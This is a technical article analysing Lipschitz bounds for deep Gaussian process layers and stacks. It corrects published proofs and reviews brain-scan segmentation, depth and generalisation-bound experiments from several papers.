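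The proof still fails with the correct difference, because taking the square root of a variance bound gives only the weak square-root bound on s described earlier.

Despite these errors, the squared claim is true for a layer with one inducing distribution, even without the annulus, and fails only when there are many. The mean satisfies the claim because 0.74 is less than 16. The standard deviation, √(σ² − Bk²), satisfies it because its squared slope is at most |B|σ⁴/ℓ², an eighth of the proposition's bound.

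### A bound that covers every distance

The joint W2 bound derived earlier for ordinary layers applies to DistGP layers almost without change. A Gaussian with C independent coordinates can be written as a vector of 2C numbers, with its C means followed by its C standard deviations. The W2 distance between two such Gaussians is the Euclidean distance between their vectors. The DistGP kernel is therefore the ordinary squared-exponential kernel applied to these vectors, and a DistGP layer is an ordinary sparse GP layer with 2C inputs.

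For one output it follows that

W2(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ (σ/ℓ) √(mᵀK⁻¹m + c²) W2(P, Q)

for every pair of diagonal Gaussians, where c is 1 unless some weighted sum of the inducing values is more uncertain after training than under the prior. In terms of their lengthscale l, the factor σ/ℓ becomes √2 σ/l. Inputs may lie anywhere relative to the inducing distributions, and their distance may be as small as one likes. Several outputs combine as they do in an ordinary layer.

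The argument relies on diagonal covariances because the W2 distance between Gaussians with correlated coordinates does not in general reduce to a Euclidean distance between vectors. The layer discards the correlations, which makes the covariances diagonal but causes the variance errors described above.

The table compares the published constant, √L, with the smallest valid constant (last column) for four layers with σ = ℓ = 1.

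| Layer | Published | Joint bound | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inducing point, m = 2, S = 0.1 | 6.26 | 2.24 | 1.29 |
| Points at 0 and 1, m = (1, −1), S = 0 | 11.1 | 2.47 | 2.24 |
| Points at 0 and 0.1, m = (1, −1), S = 0 | 803 | 20.05 | 20.0 |
| 250 nearly identical points, total weight 2, S = K | 0.36 | 2.24 | 1.21 |

In the third layer, the published constant is 40 times too large because, like the coefficient bound, it ignores the cancellation between the two bumps. In the last layer, it is too small to be a valid bound. An engineer certifying a trained DistGP layer should use the joint bound, which needs only numbers that the published formula already uses.

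### The bound for the convolution

Proposition 2 concerns a single filter A applied to C Gaussian values. The claimed Lipschitz constant is √C‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the Euclidean length of the filter's weight vector. The proof bounds squared distances, as does the proof of the first proposition.

The unsquared reading fails when C = 1 and A = 0.1. The filter then multiplies means and standard deviations by 0.1, so it shrinks every distance by a factor of 10, but the claimed constant of 0.01 would require a factor of at least 100.

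For the means, the squared claim follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives a factor of ‖A‖². The filter turns the standard deviations s₁, …, s_C into the length of the vector (A₁s₁, …, A_Cs_C). The proof therefore has to limit how much the length of this vector can change. It tries to do so by comparing two norms, the Euclidean norm ‖·‖₂ and the sum of absolute values ‖·‖₁. For two vectors u and w, it claims

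(‖u‖₂ − ‖w‖₂)² ≤ (‖u‖₁ − ‖w‖₁)²

The justification, that ‖u‖₂ never exceeds ‖u‖₁, is insufficient because an inequality between two norms does not imply the same inequality between differences of their values. For u = (1, 0) and w = (½, ½), the Euclidean norms are 1 and 0.71, while the 1-norms are both 1, so the left side is 0.086 and the right side is 0.

The argument that bounded a layer's standard deviation, the reverse triangle inequality, repairs the proof in one line:

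|‖u‖₂ − ‖w‖₂| ≤ ‖u − w‖₂ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖s − s′‖₂

where s and s′ are the two vectors of standard deviations. The filter therefore has the constant ‖A‖² for squared distances, or ‖A‖ for ordinary ones. This is the best possible constant, since a change of the means along A attains it. Proposition 2 is thus correct for squared distances, though its constant is larger than necessary by a factor of √C.

Popescu and colleagues use the proposition to set the size of the weights, so the extra factor affects the network. Their 2021 version divides each filter by its length and then by C^(1/4), so that √C‖A‖² equals 1. The 2022 version replaces C^(1/4) with C^(1/2). If C counts all 250 values in a patch, as the proof requires, ‖A‖ is 0.25 in the first version and 0.063 in the second, so a single filter shrinks every distance to at most about a quarter or a sixteenth of its original size, respectively.

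For one patch of the image, twelve filters together can have a constant up to √12 times as large as a single filter's. The constant is then at most 0.87 with the 2021 scaling and 0.22 with the 2022 scaling.

### From one patch to a whole scan

A change to a scan affects many patches at once. With 5×5×5 filters that move one voxel at a time, each voxel away from the border belongs to 125 patches. When the squared changes of all patches are added up, the change at each voxel counts up to 125 times. For ordinary distances, the convolution's constant on a whole scan is therefore at most

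√125 ≈ 11.2

times its constant on one patch. Spacing the filter's voxels further apart, as the researchers do in the second layer, leaves this factor unchanged because each voxel still belongs to 125 patches.

With twelve filters, the bound on a whole scan is 9.7 under the 2021 scaling and 2.4 under the 2022 scaling. Convolutions can reach these values. If all twelve filters have equal positive weights and every hidden mean rises by the same small amount δ, each filter's output rises by 4δ under the 2021 scaling, because 250 changes of the same sign add up. Away from the border, the distance at each voxel then grows from √2 δ to 13.8δ, a factor of 9.7.

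A filter whose weights have mixed signs responds much less to a uniform change, and the overlap does not amplify a change confined to one voxel. For a trained network, the largest singular value of the convolution, as a linear map on the whole image, is a tighter constant. It also bounds the change in the standard deviations.

Neither proposition contains an overlap factor, because each applies to one position at a time. The first layer needs this factor because its GP takes overlapping patches of the scan as inputs, but the GP that follows the convolution does not need it, since it acts on each voxel separately.

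### The brain-scan experiments

Popescu and colleagues tested DistGP-Seg, a network with three GP layers. It takes a block of 32×32×32 voxels and segments the central 16×16×16, and they assemble a whole scan from such blocks. They say they used a small number of layers because GPs require a lot of computation.

The training and test data came from UK Biobank, a study with scans of nearly 15,000 people. The researchers selected the 10% of subjects with the fewest white-matter hypointensities, a kind of visible abnormality, and used half for training and half for testing. Radiologists had confirmed that all the selected subjects were normal. The network was trained to label cerebrospinal fluid, grey matter and white matter. The reference labels came from the program SPM12, so the scores measure agreement with that program.

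The Dice score measures the overlap between a predicted region and the reference region. It equals twice the size of the overlap divided by the sum of the two regions' sizes, and 1 means perfect agreement. The comparison included three uncertainty-aware neural networks (OVA-DM, OVNNI and DUQ), built with three layers of 256 channels, and a twelve-layer U-Net, a standard segmentation network.

| Model | Cerebrospinal fluid | Grey matter | White matter |
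|---|---|---|---|
| DistGP-Seg | 0.829 | 0.823 | 0.867 |
| DUQ | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.781 |
| OVNNI | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| U-Net | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

DistGP-Seg is well ahead of the other uncertainty-aware models on two of the three tissues, but DUQ is slightly ahead on grey matter. The paper nevertheless reports that DistGP-Seg beats these models on every tissue. DistGP-Seg also comes close to the U-Net except on grey matter. This is a strong result for a three-layer GP model, and it shows that constraining the convolution did not prevent the network from learning the task.

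The second experiment used scans of 285 patients with brain tumours from the BraTS 2017 collection. The network's training scans contained no tumours, so the researchers expected tumours to have high distributional uncertainty, the part of the variance that grows with distance from the training data. They chose an uncertainty threshold from the healthy test scans, for example the value that only 5% of healthy voxels exceed. They flagged every voxel above it in the BraTS scans and computed the Dice score between the flagged voxels and the tumour labels. For the other models, they used each model's own measure of uncertainty.

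| Model | 0.1% of healthy voxels flagged | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistGP-Seg | 0.512 | 0.571 | 0.532 | 0.489 |
| OVA-DM | 0.382 | 0.428 | 0.457 | 0.410 |
| DUQ | 0.068 | 0.121 | 0.169 | 0.182 |
| OVNNI | ≤ 0.001 | ≤ 0.001 | ≤ 0.001 | ≤ 0.001 |
| VAE-LG | 0.259 | 0.407 | 0.448 | 0.303 |
| AAE-LG | 0.220 | 0.395 | 0.418 | 0.302 |

VAE-LG and AAE-LG learn to reconstruct healthy scans and flag what they reconstruct badly. Their scores come from an earlier publication with a similar set-up, so small differences from them mean little. DistGP-Seg scores highest at every threshold, leading OVA-DM by 0.075 to 0.143.

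The researchers think OVNNI fails because it ignores distances between hidden representations, OVA-DM and DUQ do better because they use distances in the last layer, and DistGP-Seg does best because it uses them in every layer. The scores only partly support this explanation. OVA-DM scores more than twice as high as DUQ at every threshold, even though both use distances in the last layer, so something else matters at least as much.

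The experiments provide even less evidence about the Lipschitz bounds. The comparison omits DistGP-Seg with unconstrained filters, so it does not show whether the constraint contributes to outlier detection. The 2021 paper also reports no value of L for its trained layers. A tumour is a large change to a scan, and detecting it requires a strong response, which a network with a very large Lipschitz constant can also produce.

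A direct test would change a scan slightly and measure how much the segmentation and the uncertainty change. For this application, the most informative test would search for the smallest change to a tumour scan that brings the tumour's voxels below the threshold. Neither version of the paper reports an adversarial attack of any kind. The only perturbation tests are in the 2022 version, where Popescu and colleagues swell and rotate MNIST digits. Each test covers one fixed family of distortions, so the tests could miss a far more damaging change of the same size in another direction.

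## What happens to the bounds when layers are stacked

In a stack, the constants of the individual layers multiply. If a function g₁ has Lipschitz constant L₁ and g₂ has L₂, then

‖g₂(g₁(x)) − g₂(g₁(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖g₁(x) − g₁(x′)‖ ≤ L₂L₁ ‖x − x′‖

Composing n layers with Lipschitz constants L₁, …, L_n gives a network with Lipschitz constant L₁L₂ ⋯ L_n. This product applies directly to a stack of DistGP layers because each layer maps one Gaussian to another without sampling. Any convolutions between the layers multiply the product by their own constants.

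The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be close to the true constant of the stack. The mean function of the one-point layer, 2 exp(−x²/2), has Lipschitz constant 1.21. It maps x ≈ 1.096 to itself, and its slope there has size 1.20. Applying the function ten times therefore gives a slope of size 6.3 at that input, while the product of the ten constants is 6.9.

The computable bounds are much worse because their errors also multiply. The norm bound for this layer is 2, which is 65% too large. For ten such layers, the bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the overestimate grows from 65% to a factor of 148.

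Each extra layer multiplies the bound by that layer's Lipschitz constant, however little it improves the predictions. When Salimbeni and Deisenroth classified MNIST digits, adding a second layer raised accuracy from 97.48% to 98.06%, and adding a third raised it to 98.11%. If each layer had a Lipschitz constant of 2, the third layer would have doubled the bound while raising accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

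### Layers that sample

The hidden value in a sampled DGP is random, so the proof has to follow distributions. Suppose the hidden values at x and x′ have distributions A and B, and the next layer turns a hidden value h into the Gaussian F(h). Assume that the layer has constant L in W2:

W2(F(h), F(h′)) ≤ L ‖h − h′‖

Pair draws h from A with draws h′ from B so that their root-mean-square distance is W2(A, B). For each pair, match draws from F(h) with draws from F(h′) as closely as possible. The mean squared distance between the matched outputs is then

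E[W2(F(h), F(h′))²] ≤ L² E‖h − h′‖² = L² W2(A, B)²

The matched outputs still have the correct distributions at x and x′. Since W2 is the smallest root-mean-square distance that any pairing can achieve, the two output distributions are at most L W2(A, B) apart. At the bottom of the stack, x and x′ are fixed points, and their W2 distance is ‖x − x′‖. Repeating the argument layer by layer gives

W2(output at x, output at x′) ≤ L₁L₂ ⋯ L_n ‖x − x′‖

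Each L can come from the single-layer bound on the output distribution. The constants grow quickly with width. A layer of ten copies of the antisymmetric example had a constant of 7.8, so stacking three such layers gives a constant of about 470. An input change of 0.01 could then move the output distribution by up to 4.7.

The bound also limits how much the DGP's predicted mean can change, because the means of two distributions never differ by more than their W2 distance. The norm bounds alone would not be enough for this, because a change in one layer's uncertainty can change the next layer's mean. For example, if the hidden value passed to the one-point layer keeps a mean of 0 but its standard deviation rises from 0.32 to 0.82, the layer's average output falls from 1.91 to 1.55.

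### What the product does not cover

The W2 bound limits the distance between exact output distributions, but a program estimates those distributions from a limited number of passes. Suppose the output has standard deviation 1 and someone estimates its mean at x and at x′ from 100 independent passes each. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.14, even when x = x′. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes 20,000 passes at each input.

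Using the same random numbers ε at both inputs removes most of this noise. The product bound then also limits the root-mean-square difference between paired passes, but an individual pair can differ by more. In a layer with one output, if the mean has constant L_μ and the standard deviation has constant L_s, the output for a given ε can change by up to (L_μ + |ε|L_s) times the change in the hidden value.

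As in a single layer, the separate output distributions at two inputs do not show how much one sampled function changes between them. In a stack of layers with m = 0 and S = K, the W2 distance between these distributions is zero for every pair of inputs, yet each sampled function may vary a great deal.

A similar argument does cover drawn functions if the two inputs are fixed in advance. The draws in different layers are independent, so each layer multiplies the expected squared distance by at most the square of its constant. The argument fails if an attacker sees the drawn function before choosing x′, as it does for a single layer.

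### When a deep prior becomes constant

Dunlop, Girolami and colleagues (2018), in *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?*, applied this reasoning to functions drawn from the prior. They considered layers with zero mean, a squared-exponential kernel and P independent outputs. If two hidden values are a distance r apart, the expected squared difference in one output is the squared kernel metric, which is at most σ²r²/ℓ². Adding up the P outputs shows that one layer multiplies the expected squared distance by at most

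β = Pσ²/ℓ²

which Dunlop and colleagues write as mσ²/w². After n layers the factor is at most βⁿ. This matches the single-layer bounds, since a layer with m = 0 and c = 1 has the constant √P σ/ℓ, whose square is β.

If β is below 1, the expected squared distance goes to zero. With β = 0.5, the root-mean-square distance after ten layers is at most a thirty-second of its original value. To get from averages to individual functions, the proof uses Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that the distance is still at least ε after n layers:

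P(distance ≥ ε) ≤ βⁿκ/ε²

Here κ is a constant that depends on the two inputs. These probabilities have a finite sum over all depths, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the distance exceeds ε at only finitely many depths, with probability 1. This holds for every ε > 0, so the distance between the two outputs tends to zero as depth grows, with probability 1.

Theorem 4 states that convergence holds for all pairs of inputs at once. Its proof covers a countable dense set of inputs and extends the result by continuity. A sequence of continuous functions can converge on a dense set and fail to converge elsewhere, so the extension needs a further argument. The proof is complete for any pair fixed in advance.

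A stack in this regime is robust to input changes only because its output hardly depends on the input. Dunlop and colleagues point out that wide layers are less likely to meet the condition β < 1, which requires a lengthscale above σ with one output and above 10σ with 100 outputs.

### The exact threshold

The condition β < 1 is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Kozdoba and Mannor (2026), in *How Deep Are Deep GPs, Really?*, found the exact threshold for the same kernel. When two hidden values are close, one layer multiplies their squared distance by about Xσ²/ℓ², where X is the sum of P squared standard normal numbers. The average of X is P, so the average factor is β. Over many layers the factors multiply, so the logarithm of the distance changes by a sum of independent terms, and whether the distance shrinks depends on the average of log X. That average is smaller than log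 P because a few large values of X raise the average of X more than the average of log X.

The outputs converge when ℓ/σ is above √2 exp(ψ(P/2)/2), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

| Layer width P | Lengthscale that guarantees β < 1 | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 1.00σ | 0.53σ |
| 10 | above 3.16σ | 3.00σ |
| 100 | above 10.00σ | 9.95σ |

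Below the threshold, the distance between two outputs settles into a distribution that is the same for every pair of distinct inputs, however close. Small input changes therefore do not stay small. With width 100 and ℓ = 5σ, about half the threshold, a typical layer doubles a small distance, so a difference of a millionth of σ grows to about σ after 20 layers.

Kozdoba and Mannor report that at width 100, the outputs at different inputs visibly depend on each other only when the lengthscale is between 0.99 and 1 times the threshold. At shorter lengthscales the outputs look independent, and at longer ones they become identical. In a very deep, wide prior, similar inputs therefore give similar but distinguishable outputs only within a very narrow range of lengthscales. Training can move the layers away from the prior, so a trained stack may behave differently.

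### Why the average slope misleads

Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues (2014) studied the slopes of functions drawn from the same kind of prior in *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks*. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a composition (the matrix of its partial derivatives) is the product of the layers' Jacobians. At any one input, the entries of all the layers' Jacobians are independent Gaussians with variance σ²/ℓ². In one dimension, the slope of an n-layer function is therefore a product of n independent Gaussians.

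Duvenaud and colleagues considered the choice σ²/ℓ² = π/2. The average size of a layer's slope is √(2/π) σ/ℓ, which equals 1 for this choice, so the average size of the whole slope stays at 1 for any number of layers. Other summaries of the same slope move in opposite directions:

| Layers | Average size of the slope | Average squared slope | Typical slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
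| 2 | 1 | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1 | 9.56 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1 | 91 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 1 | 8,400 | 0.00028 |

The average square is (π/2)ⁿ. The typical slope is the geometric mean, which comes from averaging logarithms. For a standard normal number g, Kozdoba and Mannor give the average of log g² as −γ − log 2 = −1.27, where γ is Euler's constant, 0.577. Halving this gives the average of log |g|, and adding log(σ/ℓ) = 0.226 gives −0.409 per layer. After ten layers, the typical slope is exp(−4.09) = 0.017. (The formula that Duvenaud and colleagues print for the logarithm of the slope is actually the one for the squared slope. Used as printed, it would give 0.00028 for ten layers.)

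The columns are consistent with each other because a minority of slopes are steep. The logarithm of a ten-layer slope has a standard deviation of 3.5, so slopes 30 times larger or smaller than is typical are common. At a given input, about one in nine drawn functions has a slope above 1. The average squared slope of 91 comes mainly from much rarer slopes in the hundreds.

An upper bound can therefore grow with depth while most functions flatten. For two fixed inputs, the product of the layer constants is (σ/ℓ)¹⁰ = 9.6, the square root of 91. This equals the root-mean-square slope exactly, so the bound is tight in that sense, but rare steep functions contribute most to this average. A Lipschitz constant that holds for every pair of inputs must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere, so it is even less informative about the typical slope.

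The example also lies between the two collapse conditions. Its β is 1.57, so the theorem of Dunlop and colleagues does not apply. Its lengthscale of 0.80σ is above the exact threshold of 0.53σ, so two fixed inputs still converge to the same output. Duvenaud and colleagues plotted a ten-layer draw that stays between 0.88 and 0.93 for inputs from −4 to 4.

The singular values of the Jacobian measure how much the function stretches small changes in different directions. Duvenaud and colleagues found that in stacks with five outputs per layer, the largest singular value increasingly dominates the others as layers are added. After ten layers of a two-dimensional example, there was usually only one direction in which a small move changed the output. When the input has many dimensions, little of a random perturbation lies along such a direction, but an attacker can choose one that does. In Duvenaud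 and colleagues' simulations with more than 100 outputs per layer, the singular values stayed relatively even for hundreds of layers. Wider layers therefore delay this loss of directions, although they also raise β.

### Connecting every layer to the input

Duvenaud and colleagues, following a suggestion by Radford Neal, proposed giving each layer the original input x alongside the previous layer's output. Fifty-layer stacks built this way had singular values of roughly the same size.

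The upper bound for such a stack follows from the distance between the combined inputs. If the previous layers have constant C, the pair (h, x) changes by at most √(C² + 1) times the input change. A layer with constant L then gives

new C ≤ L √(C² + 1)

When L is below 1, C levels off at L/√(1 − L²) instead of going to zero. For L² = 0.5, that limit is 1. When L = 1, C grows like the square root of the depth. When L = 2, ten layers give C = 1,182, compared with 1,024 for an ordinary stack. The connection therefore prevents collapse but does not control the growth of C when L is above 1.

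Dunlop and colleagues derive the same result for the prior. With β below 1, their bound on the expected squared distance tends to β/(1 − β) times the squared input distance as layers are added. An upper bound that stays above zero does not prove that the distance also stays above zero, so they note only that their convergence proof no longer works. But the last layer receives x and x′ directly, so the expected squared distance between its outputs is at least what a single layer acting on x and x′ would give.

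### Residual layers

A residual layer adds its output to its input:

h_new = h + g(h)

Salimbeni and Deisenroth use an identity mean function in their inner layers, which makes each one a residual layer of the form x + g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant L, the triangle inequality gives the layer a constant of at most 1 + L, so a stack of n such layers has a constant of at most (1 + L)ⁿ.

The residual form has a higher upper bound than an ordinary layer. For L = 0.5, the bound is about 0.001 for ten ordinary layers and about 58 for ten residual layers. However, the 0.001 is a sign of collapse, and the residual form is useful because it can keep different inputs apart if L is below 1. The corrections have to shrink as the number of layers grows for the upper bound to stay moderate. If each of n residual layers has L = a/n, the upper bound for the whole stack is at most eᵃ for every n.

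For functions drawn from a zero-mean prior, the distance between two hidden values typically grows more slowly than the triangle inequality allows. The random correction is as likely to push them together as apart, so the cross term in the squared distance averages to zero. Each layer then multiplies the expected squared distance by at most 1 + β. With β = 0.1, ten layers increase the root-mean-square distance by a factor of at most 1.61, while the triangle inequality allows 15.6.

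### Continuous depth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-depth Deep Gaussian Processes*, start from a different sensitivity. Their Proposition 3.1 concerns how much the training objective changes when the parameters change, with the random numbers in the sampler held fixed. If the sampled layers have Lipschitz constants λ₁, …, λ_n with respect to their inputs, the bound is proportional to

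√(Σₖ (λₖ₊₁ ⋯ λ_n)²)

plus a term for the KL divergences that grows like √n. Each summand follows a parameter change in layer k through all the later layers. With ten layers, the square root is 591 for λ = 2 and 3.2 for λ = 1.

The proposition does not bound the response to an input change. It assumes the constants λ, although the single-layer bounds can supply them. For one output and fixed noise ε, a valid choice is

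λ = (σ/ℓ)(√(mᵀK⁻¹m) + |ε|c)

Li and colleagues replace the stack of layers with a hidden value h_t that moves gradually as a depth variable t runs from 0 to T:

dh_t = f_t(h_t) dt + σ_t dw_t

The drift f_t determines the direction of movement at depth t, and w_t is Brownian noise. One model, CDGP, places a GP prior on the drift as a function of both h and t. The other, FlowDGP, draws a drift from a GP at depth 0 and uses a small neural network to change it with depth.

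Their Theorem 4.1 again compares two settings of the parameters. If the drift has Lipschitz constant L_h in the hidden value and L_θ in the parameters, the final hidden values differ by at most

L_θ (exp(L_h T) − 1)/L_h

times the parameter difference. The same reasoning gives a bound for inputs. Start two paths at x and x′ with the same noise and the same parameters. The noise cancels in their difference, which can then grow at a rate of at most L_h times its size. At depth T, the distance is at most exp(L_h T)‖x − x′‖.

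With continuous depth, the bound is no longer an explicit product over layers, but it still grows exponentially with T. With L_h = 1, the constant for inputs is 2.7 at T = 1 and 22,000 at T = 10. This constant is the limit of the residual product as the number of layers grows and each layer's correction shrinks.

Corollary 4.2 removes this growth under a stronger condition. It assumes that the drift pulls any two hidden values together at a rate of at least μ, and it bounds the sensitivity to parameters by L_θ/μ at every depth. Neither model enforces this condition, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The mean drift of a sparse squared-exponential GP with zero prior mean cannot satisfy it over the whole space, because the difference between drifts would have to grow in proportion to the distance between hidden values, and the mean of such a GP is bounded. Adding a linear term −ah with a large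 enough coefficient a would solve this problem for the mean drift.

### The depth experiments

Li and colleagues illustrate the corollary with a separate one-dimensional equation. They use 5,000 pairs of paths with shared noise to measure the change in the final hidden value per unit change in a parameter θ.

| Drift | T = 1 | T = 4 | T = 8 | Bound for every depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5h − 0.5 tanh(h) + θ | 0.637 | 1.002 | 1.023 | 2 |
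| −h − 0.5 tanh(h) + θ | 0.521 | 0.672 | 0.673 | 1 |
| 0.25h + θ | 1.136 | 6.870 | 25.542 | none |

The last row agrees with the formula in Theorem 4.1 to within 0.1%. Exponential growth therefore occurs for some drifts, and no sharper formula can hold for all drifts with the same constants.

The main depth test used a one-dimensional function with several frequencies, a cusp and a near-jump, with 300 training points and 500 test points. The ordinary DGP's test error and likelihood worsened sharply as the number of layers rose from 1 to 10. The residual DGP did better but also degraded at larger depths. CDGP stayed stable as T rose from 1 to 10.

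The two tests are not equivalent, because the continuous models always used three numerical steps in the test of T, so raising T only lengthened each step. With L_h = 1 and T = 10, three steps have an input constant of at most (1 + 10/3)³ ≈ 81, far below the 22,000 of the continuous equation. Another test raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, but at T = 1, so neither test combined many steps with a large T.

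On six further regression tasks, also with 300 training points each, the researchers chose 2, 3 or 5 layers for both kinds of DGP. The table gives the root-mean-square test error. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

| Task | Sparse GP | DGP | Residual DGP | CDGP | FlowDGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed noise | 0.309 | 0.321 | 0.311 | 0.231 | 0.235 |
| Input-dependent noise | 1.023 | 1.012 | 0.823 | 0.856 | 0.819 |
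| Changing lengthscale | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.676 | 0.634 | 0.377 |
| Robot arm | 1.051 | 1.050 | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 |
| Bike rentals | 1.162 | 1.182 | 1.126 | 1.122 | 0.934 |
| Appliance energy | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.804 |

Residual connections helped most on the robot-arm task, where the ordinary DGP did no better than predicting the average. But a single sparse GP did no better there either, and its error was within 0.02 of the ordinary DGP's on every task, so the ordinary DGP's poor scores are weak evidence that stacking amplified anything. None of these experiments perturbed the inputs, so they test trainability and accuracy rather than robustness.

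### Building the bound into the prior

A modeller can also restrict the prior to functions with limited slopes. Bachoc and Lagnoux (2021), in *Posterior contraction rates for constrained deep Gaussian processes*, condition the layers on two kinds of constraint. The outputs of every layer except the last must stay between −1 and 1 on the cube [−1, 1]^d, and each partial derivative of every layer from the second onwards must stay below a fixed constant K_{h,i,j} on that layer's input cube.

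The constraint on values keeps each hidden value inside the cube where the next layer's derivative limits apply. The layers' Lipschitz constants can therefore be multiplied to bound the whole stack, even though each constant holds only on the cube. If a layer has d inputs and P outputs, and each partial derivative is at most K in absolute value, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most K√(dP). With 30 inputs and 30 outputs, a bound of 1 requires K = 1/30.

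The first layer has no derivative constraint, so the product bounds how much the stack's output can change with the first hidden layer, but not with x. A bound from input to output would also require constraining the first layer's derivative, which needs a kernel whose draws are differentiable.

Bachoc and Lagnoux use the constraints to prove rates at which the posterior concentrates around the true function in density estimation and classification. In their examples, including Matérn layers, these rates match the best possible ones for standard classes of functions. The theorems assume that the true layer functions satisfy the constraints with a margin, with derivatives at most half the smallest limit.

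The exact posterior keeps the constraints, because conditioning on data cannot give positive probability to functions that the prior excludes. The Gaussian approximation N(m, S) used in sparse layers can violate them. Drawing functions until one satisfies the constraints can also be very slow, because the probability of satisfying them is positive but can be tiny. With σ = 1 and 30 outputs, the probability that all the outputs lie between −1 and 1 at a single input is about 10⁻⁵.

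### Lipschitz constants in generalisation bounds

Föll and Steinwart (2019), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Deep Gaussian Processes*, use the product of layer constants for another purpose. A PAC-Bayesian bound limits, with high probability, how much worse a model does on new data than on the data already observed. In one version of their bound, they assume that the mean function of each layer is Lipschitz and multiply the constants to get L. They then cover the input region with small balls and use L to limit how many balls they need to cover the outputs. This adds the term

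Q log(NL)/√N

to the bound, where Q is the number of inputs and N the number of observations.

A large product of layer constants adds little when it enters through a logarithm. With Q = 10, N = 50,000 and ten layers that each have Lipschitz constant 2, the product L = 1,024 adds only 0.31. A certificate against input changes contains L itself, so the same product allows the output to move 1,024 times as far as the input.

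Their theorems also assume a "stochastic Lipschitz condition", which compares a layer's mean function with the version of that function for uncertain parameters. In the time-series experiments, they set the condition's constant to the largest jump between successive predicted values. That jump may not bound the changes between other points, and they do not divide it by the distance between inputs. The norm bound would replace the assumed ordinary Lipschitz constants of sparse layers' means with numbers computed from the trained layers.

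## Why an upper bound does not keep different inputs apart

A layer that returns the same output for every input has Lipschitz constant zero. Perturbing the input can't change the output, and later layers can't recover anything about the input from that output. An upper bound alone therefore can't guarantee that a network keeps different inputs apart.

That guarantee requires a lower bound as well. A map g is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants a > 0 and L such that

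a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. The constant L keeps near inputs near, and a keeps far inputs far. It is easy to run the two claims together. In a remark on their bound for DistGP layers, Popescu and colleagues write that it will keep the distance between outliers and inliers constant, but an upper bound allows that distance to shrink to zero.

### Which task needs which bound

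Robustness to small perturbations requires a small upper bound L. Outlier detection requires the lower bound a to be well above zero, so that a scan unlike the training data stays unlike it inside the network. Popescu and colleagues draw the same distinction elsewhere in the same paper, where they say that the upper bound limits the network's response to meaningless changes and the lower bound ensures that it responds to meaningful ones.

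The upper bound has a secondary use in outlier detection. Disguising an outlier as an inlier at a GP layer requires a large change to that layer's input, 0.8ℓ in the earlier example. If the layers before it have a combined Lipschitz constant C, an attacker has to move the original input by at least 0.8ℓ/C. But the bound gives no protection if those layers already map the unaltered outlier among the inliers.

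A classifier must separate the classes, but it can discard differences within a class. Separating the classes also sets a minimum for L. If two images from different classes are a distance of 2 apart and their scores must differ by 1, L must be at least 0.5.

### Distance awareness and feature collapse

Liu and colleagues (2020) call a prediction distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty increases with the input's distance from the training data. As Popescu and colleagues quote the definition, the measure must be an increasing function of

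E‖x* − x‖²

where x* is the new input and the average runs over training inputs x.

Taken literally, this average is a poor choice. It equals the squared distance from x* to the mean of the data, plus a constant. If half the training inputs are at −3 and half at 3, the average is 9 at x* = 0 and 18 at x* = 3. Under the definition, uncertainty should then be lower in the empty gap than at the data. A GP instead has low variance near the training inputs and high variance in the gap. Distance to the nearest training input fits the intended meaning better.

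Popescu and colleagues tested the effect of a gap in the training data by training on inputs from 0 to 2 and from 4 to 6.5. The uncertainties of a three-layer DistGP network closely resembled those of a single sparse GP.

When a GP is the last layer of a deeper network, its variance depends on distances between hidden representations. Liu and colleagues therefore also require these distances to approximately match distances between inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) study feature collapse, a severe failure of this condition in which clearly different inputs have nearly the same hidden representation. If an outlier has the same representation as an inlier, the last layer must give both the same variance.

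Training can encourage this. Popescu and colleagues adapt an argument by Ober and colleagues (2021) about GPs whose inputs come from a trainable network. Let R be the correlation matrix of the function values at N training inputs. Without noise, and apart from a constant, the log marginal likelihood is

−½ log det(σ²R) − ½ yᵀ(σ²R)⁻¹y

At the best value of σ², the last term equals −N/2 for any hidden representations. Any further gain has to come from the determinant, which becomes small when the representations are highly correlated.

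Two training points show when merging them pays. If both targets are 1 and the correlation is ρ, choosing the best σ² leaves

½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

plus a constant. This is 0 at ρ = 0, 1.47 at ρ = 0.9 and 2.65 at ρ = 0.99, so the likelihood increases as the two representations merge. If the targets are 1 and −1, the sign reverses and merging them lowers the likelihood. Training thus rewards the network for merging inputs that share a target. An outlier has no target in the training data, so no term in the objective keeps it apart.

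### A lower bound from residual layers

A residual layer x + g(x) has a lower bound whenever its correction g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1. By the triangle inequality,

‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − L)‖x − x′‖

Each layer therefore multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L. Over ten layers, the limits are as follows.

| L of each correction | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor |
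|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 57.7 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 |

With L = 0.5, the stack can't map two different inputs to the same point, but it can bring them a thousand times closer together. A useful lower bound therefore needs small corrections, just as a moderate upper bound does.

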